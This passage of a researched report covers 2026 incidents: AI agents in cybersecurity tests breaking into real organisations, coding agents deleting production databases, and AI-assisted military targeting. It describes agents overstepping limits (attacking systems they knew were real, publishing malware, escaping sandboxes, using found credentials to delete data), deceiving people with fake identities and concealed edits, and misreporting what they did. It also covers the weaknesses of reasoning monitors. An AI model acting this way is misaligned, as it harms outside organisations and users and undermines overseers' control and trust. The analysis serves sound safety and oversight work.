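The assessment has large gaps, mostly because of limits that OpenAI set and the investigators agreed to. It covers mainly 7 to 13 July, so it leaves out the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. These limits affect exact counts more than the broad findings about the message board, which left a huge written record.

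### Three incidents in Anthropic's old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers.

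In each test, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its instructions set no limits on where it could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

In the most damaging incident, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real but carried on. Twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

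In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

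In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped. In the Mythos 5 case, the registry's security systems removed the malicious package. Nobody intervened in the four Opus 4.7 runs.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest ones in April. It began notifying the companies on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Before this, Anthropic had generally run automated checks after the tests, on only a sample of transcripts. A check of a random 0.2% of these runs, the rate it used for some internal traffic, would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the six runs involved.

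Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates how readily Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because the total includes runs in which it may never have had a working connection. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, again because the site had the same name as the fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

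### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break through a simulated network, for instance to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. A sandbox separated them from AISI's other systems. But Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

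In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them or their coding agents run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

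AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A few accounts give a total of 17, including *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It attributes 15 of the 17 to Mythos 5, apparently from mistaking that model's count for the total and subtracting GPT-5.6 Sol's two. The correct total is 19, which is also the figure in AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026).

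The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then, other people had prevented the worst outcomes. A maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

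Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These proportions are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, since some agents picked up where others had left off. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. These errors don't explain all the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

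### Badly sealed tests or badly behaved models

Several security specialists blamed the people who built the tests. One said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". A lot of evidence supports this view. Claude got online because someone had left a connection open, and AISI had provided one on purpose. The testers had also removed protections that ordinary customers' agents have. OpenAI found that running its models with the same instructions and software as its products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

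However, poor security doesn't explain why agents carried on when they had reason to stop. Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four runs after it recognised that its target was real, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Agents behaved similarly when nobody had asked for any hacking. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training tried to get through the package server to reach online files that it needed for a spreadsheet task but couldn't open. IST cites another OpenAI model that was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post them publicly.

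Training is a likely cause of the break-ins. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by breaking out of a task's intended setup, and that such probing became more common during part of the main model's training. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This is fairly good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to break-ins, but Anthropic deliberately chose tasks that allowed cheating, and ordinary training includes far more tasks that don't.

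In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By 31 August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them keep going) and recklessness (being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task). According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic accepted in September that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. For its later analysis, the company reran parts of the transcripts and examined the model's internal activity.

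That correction also weakens the case for monitoring models through their written reasoning. A monitor reading the Mythos 5 transcript would have found an innocent explanation for the attack that may not have been the real one. But the transcript also contained a clear warning that the act would be wrong on the real internet, and a monitor that knew the connection was open could have stopped the run there.

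Both explanations therefore seem right. Better-sealed tests would have prevented most of these incidents, but agents in ordinary use often need internet access, so operators can't rely on isolation alone. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Staff could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so the incidents fall short of loss of control as the first section defined it, although IST rates them at Level 2 on its own loss-of-control scale. I find it more worrying that some testers took a long time to discover what their agents had done.

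Some critics suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI may well benefit from making its models look powerful, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before anyone linked it to OpenAI, so the incident itself was not a publicity stunt. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law. Hutchins thinks the law is unclear, because the offence requires someone to break in knowingly and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

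### What the testers changed

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work on the family of models behind most of the attack, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training the main model and others derived from it. It has removed the package server from the environment where agents run, and high-risk tests can no longer reach the internet even indirectly. It has also extended monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools.

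The most useful change may be to how OpenAI responds to serious alerts. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, a far shorter time than the nine days OpenAI took in July. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

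OpenAI also plans to use automatic graders more widely in training to discourage unsafe behaviour. If the graders read the models' reasoning, this could make the models harder to monitor.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting its own tests, it added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found that no model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had made use of several faulty setups, but this did not lead to any break-ins outside the sandbox.

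Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that each task is solvable, monitor the agent as it works, and state its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's tests, the claim was false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional. An instruction would have applied even with the connection open.

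AISI now requires its testers to justify giving an agent internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Most of what is known about these remedies comes from the organisations that adopted them. METR and Redwood didn't assess OpenAI's plans, although Anthropic and AISI both said in August that they intended to have METR review their incidents too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, which goes well beyond what OpenAI asked it to examine.

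According to IST, by 6 August a cybersecurity subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups had written to Congress and the White House to ask for a federal investigation. OpenAI can choose much of what it presents in a briefing, but investigators with legal powers could demand the transcripts and internal messages from May and June, when the company's staff first saw what the agents were doing.

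## Business agents that deleted data or exceeded their permissions

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an agent that deletes its own company's data usually doesn't have to break in, because the company has already given it access or left a password where it can find one. The best-documented cases show fairly clearly why the damage was so large. The frequency of such incidents is much less clear, because most of the figures come from surveys by companies that sell products for controlling agents.

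### How PocketOS lost its database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing.

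The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a mismatch between login credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This required an API token, a kind of password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

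PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system executed it without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, it also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

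Railway eventually recovered the database, as Crane later confirmed. The company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's in several ways.

| | Crane, during the outage | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less power? | No, every token can do everything | Yes, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
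| Were the backups gone? | Yes, they went with the volume | No, they only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite |
| Could the data be recovered? | Railway couldn't say | Yes, all of it |

Railway was in a better position to know about the backups, but it and Crane both seem partly right about the token. Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where they work, for example to one project or environment, whereas Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. A token for managing the live site's web addresses presumably has to reach the live environment, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the database.

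### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but not his own company. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames PocketOS for giving an agent access to its live systems. If Crane's account is accurate, nobody gave the agent that access deliberately, but this barely matters for security, because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, which would have been a risk even without AI.

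Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but they didn't stop this one. The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule may not have covered it if read literally. Crane seems right to conclude that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it acts on have to enforce the limits.

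When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though Crane calls this one a confession. The agent's actions are better evidence. It looked for a credential nobody had given it for the task and used it to delete something without being asked.

Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately and the customer couldn't undo it, although the same deletion made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletion commands sent by programs and has delayed the deletion of backups. The agent caused the deletion, but Railway's design was probably the main reason it led to a weekend-long outage. Railway was also in the best position to fix the problem, since one change protected all its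 customers.

Abdelwahab is less convincing about Railway's newer connection for agents. He says it offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the PocketOS agent used an old connection that still worked and wasn't designed for agents, and another agent could do the same if it found a powerful enough token.

### Replit and two later cases

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier on Replit, a service for building and hosting software with an AI agent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then incorrectly told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit responded by automatically separating development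 databases from live ones.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. On the day that report appeared, the database-tool company Prisma said agents kept wiping live databases. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced that the next version of Prisma's software would have no reset command.

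In another case, from October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. If months of work really are gone, the producers had no usable copy elsewhere. The evidence for both 2026 cases is weaker than for PocketOS, where the customer and the hosting company each published an account.

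### Why an approval might not have helped

Requiring a person's approval might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and contained no reference to the live system, so a programmer who believed the agent was working in staging could have read it carefully and still allowed it. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. That would help more than just an "allow" button, provided the message included what was about to be deleted.

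Several other safeguards would have worked without anyone judging the command correctly. If the token had been unable to delete volumes, the agent would have received an error. If Railway had already applied its 48-hour delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion almost immediately. If PocketOS had stored a nightly copy with a different company, it would have lost at most a day of bookings.

Any one of these safeguards would have kept the damage small. Their absence is the main difference between PocketOS and a single failed approval, because a careless click causes serious harm only if nothing else limits the damage. In the Replit case, for example, Lemkin's agent ignored a direct instruction, but the rollback saved his data. An automatic check like Claude Code's might also have blocked the command, but such checks miss some dangerous actions.

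A delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers' businesses depended on the data. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year, a 48-hour window would probably pass before anyone noticed.

### What the business surveys measure

Individual cases show how agents delete data, but not how often. Dataiku, a software company, had The Harris Poll survey 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53% of the British CIOs had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. This description of the incidents is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it covers anything from a badly worded email to a deleted database.

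The British sample was probably small. The previous Harris survey for Dataiku included only 75 British CIOs out of 600, all from organisations with annual revenues above $500 million, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the new sample was split evenly between the eight countries, about 86 of the CIOs were British, and the true British figure could be between about 42% and 64%. The gap with the other countries would still be too large for chance to explain. But British CIOs may notice more violations, or count more things as violations.

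Only 49% of respondents could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than a day to detect a malicious agent. Without a record of what their agents did, companies can't reliably count how often the agents broke their rules.

Other surveys report higher figures. Nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed by Salt Security had "confirmed or suspected" an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, according to Campus Technology's *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (2026). The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). These two surveys apparently count more kinds of event, and suspected odd actions are much more common than actions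 that harm a customer, so the three results don't necessarily conflict.

All three figures count companies or people, and a company counts once whether it had one incident or fifty. The share of companies affected could therefore rise steeply as companies run more agents, even if each agent stayed equally reliable. Suppose every agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, independently of the others. A company with ten agents then has about a 1% chance of at least one incident, while a company with a thousand has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

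### Are businesses giving agents more freedom?

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing computers and user accounts, asked about permissions rather than incidents. Its *New Study* (2026) found that the share of organisations allowing high-risk actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26% in six months. The share requiring a person to review such actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25%. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) describes high-risk actions as those carried out directly in critical databases, live systems and communication platforms.

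JumpCloud's announcement doesn't give the sample size or the exact question. The starting figures probably come from the survey behind JumpCloud's *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), which covered 825 IT leaders in September 2025, half in the US and half in the UK, at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. With samples of that size, a rise from 11% to 26% would be far too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect a change in who responded. The share of organisations that called themselves mature users of AI fell from 40% to 23% between the two surveys, a big drop for similar organisations in such a short time.

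The announcement's full title overstates the 26% by saying that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI. Krishna reports that another 44% rely on automated review after the fact. If the two groups don't overlap, 70% have no person checking high-risk actions in advance. That is serious, but automated review is still some oversight, and it may alert a person who can repair the damage.

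A survey by the news site VentureBeat points the other way. VentureBeat asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share doing or planning this fell from 75% in July to 56% in August 2026. Companies rarely change their working practices that much in a month, so the fall may reflect revised plans or a different mix of respondents. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. That is compatible with JumpCloud's 26%, since some companies don't hesitate and others can hesitate but still go ahead.

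JumpCloud's result is the more direct evidence because it describes current practice, and it fits the rapid spread of agents. But JumpCloud benefits from alarm about unsupervised agents, since its announcement promotes a product for controlling their access. Dataiku (2026) also launched a product for governing agents in March. Both companies therefore have a reason to choose broad questions and publicise the most worrying results, though the answers may still be true.

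A statistical office or a university would have less of a stake in the answers. The closest official source is the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which combines a survey with in-depth interviews and covers AI use, spending, barriers and usage policies. Surveys like this can show how widely businesses use AI, which is needed to estimate a failure rate, but they can't replace a count of failures.

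### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Two public collections of AI failures include the PocketOS case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one, which summarises each event and explains why it is labelled an incident (something that caused harm) or a hazard (something that could have). The other, the AI Incident Database, stores news reports about each event. Such collections are useful for showing that a type of failure happens and for finding features that cases share. For example, an engineer who read a dozen entries on deleted databases would learn to keep backups separately from the database.

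Incident databases are less reliable on the details of a single case. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss". A news report in the AI Incident Database describes months of data as wiped out. Both descriptions match what Crane believed that weekend, but Railway later recovered everything. News coverage tends to be heaviest before anyone knows the final damage, so a database built from it can make failures look worse than they were.

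The collections also miss failures that stay private. PocketOS became known because its founder wrote a furious post about it, and many companies would rather not tell their customers that they lost the bookings. The number of incidents that reach a database depends on three things:

*reported incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share of incidents that become public*

A rise in reported incidents could come from more agents, more incidents per agent, or a larger share of incidents becoming public. For example, reported incidents might rise from 100 to 150 in a year when the number of agents doubles. If the share that becomes public stays the same, total incidents have risen by half, but incidents per agent have fallen by a quarter. If journalists become twice as likely to report each incident, total incidents have fallen too.

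*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reports an estimate that large companies use three million agents, based on the software company Gravitee's survey of 750 technology executives. The resulting ratio of about one case per 16,000 agents means very little, because the 188 are only the cases Cyera could find, the three million is an extrapolation, and the two figures may not cover the same countries or period. Actions would be a better denominator than agents, since an agent that runs all day has far more chances to fail than one that someone opens once a month.

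Hosting companies are better placed to measure a rate because they record every command. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, so it could calculate the share that customers undo. It would also need a way to tell agents from people and ordinary scripts, since its system accepted the PocketOS agent's command just as it would have accepted one from a script.

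## Human control of AI in military targeting

Nobody can undo an air strike, so people have to catch a wrong target before the weapon launches. US commanders say that a person still makes every final decision. But AI now helps produce targets so quickly that people may check them very little before deciding, and the military has published little about how much checking it does.

### How Maven supports a strike

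The Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, helps military staff choose targets and passes orders to the units that fire. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 army exercise in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite pictures, suggested a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After the soldiers agreed that it was a tank (an old one, out of service), the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

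In regular use, algorithms search each new satellite image for objects such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. Maven shows the detections to the whole staff in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Staff then have to confirm the target, match a weapon to it and get permission to strike. Without Maven, this process is inefficient and prone to error, according to a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

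People therefore make at least two decisions: whether the picture really shows a missile launcher, and whether to attack it. Deciding whether to attack requires information that may not be in the picture, such as who else is nearby.

The first decision matters too, because the software makes mistakes. In tests made public by 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it did worse outside deserts. The current version may be much better.

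The main gain from AI in targeting is speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The effect on control depends on what the other 1,980 people did. Copying coordinates between systems adds nothing to control, but some of them presumably also noticed mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

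### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to be public.

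The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Its requirements depend mainly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
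| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Autonomous, with an operator supervising | The weapon, but the operator can stop it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses, such as protecting a ship from incoming missiles |
| Autonomous, with no supervision | The weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. They check that it allows human judgment and that it attacks only within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. All the weapons in the table, including semi-autonomous ones, need realistic testing, trained operators and clear procedures for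 switching functions off.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. That is partly reasonable, since a single minimum review time wouldn't suit both a crew that may have seconds to defend a ship and staff who may have weeks to plan a strike on a building. But the directive could set different minimums for different situations, and it sets none. It also doesn't limit how many targets one person may approve or how old the intelligence may be.

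It can also be unclear what an operator has selected. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a particular tank formation that an operator chose, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of drones sent to attack a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it's unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one.

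Maven raises a different problem, because the directive covers weapons and Maven is software that helps people choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rules should cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself. That change would probably have little effect on Maven at first, beyond requiring it to meet the testing and training rules. The directive already counts software that finds and prioritises targets as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. A later version of Maven that selected targets by itself could need it.

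The US military may be considering letting AI start targeting actions under human control, whereas people start them now. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays Western press reports that a revised US targeting doctrine foresees this change. This is only weak evidence because Sputnik is Russian state media.

In June, a US Senate committee approved draft rules that would fill some of the gaps. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require systems to have a way for people to intervene, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. Those records would make it much easier to investigate a mistaken strike. However, the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office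 that would test the systems. A blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), reports that government auditors found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed.

### How much time reviewers had for each target

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with the help of Maven, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

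This doesn't mean that people spent 86 seconds on each target. Several teams can review different targets at once, and they can start before the war does:

*review time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets*

The table assumes 1,000 targets, teams that work around the clock in shifts, and one team per target.

| Reviewing teams | If review takes place over 24 hours | If review takes place over the previous 30 days |
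|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 hours |

The 30-day column fits buildings better because they don't move, while the 24-hour column fits mobile missile launchers, which may move within a day. If intelligence staff, lawyers and planners each have to check every target in turn, each group gets only part of that time. There seems to be no public information on how many teams the US military used or when they started.

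Adding teams doesn't speed up a step that only one person can do. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Commanders can delegate approvals or approve targets in batches, but a batch approval involves less judgment about each target.

By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000 targets. The pace after the first day averaged roughly one target every three and a half minutes, which would give ten teams about 35 minutes for each. This was slower than on the first day, but staff had less time to prepare before the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", and that this made meaningful human control increasingly difficult.

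The army has aimed for an even faster pace. Its ultimate goal, according to the CSET report quoted by Army Times, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split them evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Not every tactical decision is a strike, but at that speed most of the checking would have to be automatic.

### The strike on the school in Minab

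On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor writes that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to some other reports, 123 children died.

The accounts of what went wrong come from different sources, and none includes a published US investigation.

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| US officials, through press reports that O'Connor summarises | US forces were involved, and the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI |
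| Unreleased Pentagon review, as reported in September | Outdated intelligence, fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system |
| Palantir | No evidence that its software was at fault |
| President Trump, in July | The evidence of US responsibility is "AI" |

The account of the Pentagon review comes from International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The headline goes further than the article's summary, which lists AI as one of three contributing factors. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) includes Palantir's reply. Zhang's *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (2026) reports the president's remark and that internal Pentagon investigations had acknowledged US responsibility.

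By 26 November, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. The Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) says that the United Nations has called the strike a war crime. That judgement concerns legal responsibility and doesn't establish what part the software played.

The officials and Palantir could both be right. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military hadn't updated its record of it. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass an outdated record to everyone who relies on it. Staff may have trusted the record because it came from the system, which would be automation bias. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether anyone looked at a recent image of the site, or what was in the ignored warnings.

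More review time would have helped only if someone had used it to check whether the site was still military. A reviewer could spend an hour confirming a building's coordinates without learning that it was now a school. A safeguard that doesn't depend on a reviewer's suspicion might work better, such as a rule that blocks a strike unless someone has checked a recent image of the building.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. In his view, whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. That seems right for preventing repeated mistakes, but checking after a strike can't prevent the deaths it caused.

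People also make targeting errors without AI. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. Maven might reduce the error rate per target, but there is no public count of wrong targets to test this. Even if it does, the total number of errors could rise because the military can strike many more targets with it.

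### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude when the war began. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A developer that can't see how a military uses its model can't directly check whether the military keeps to agreed limits.

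Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over such limits. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said that current AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't want to use Claude for either purpose but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions.

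On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

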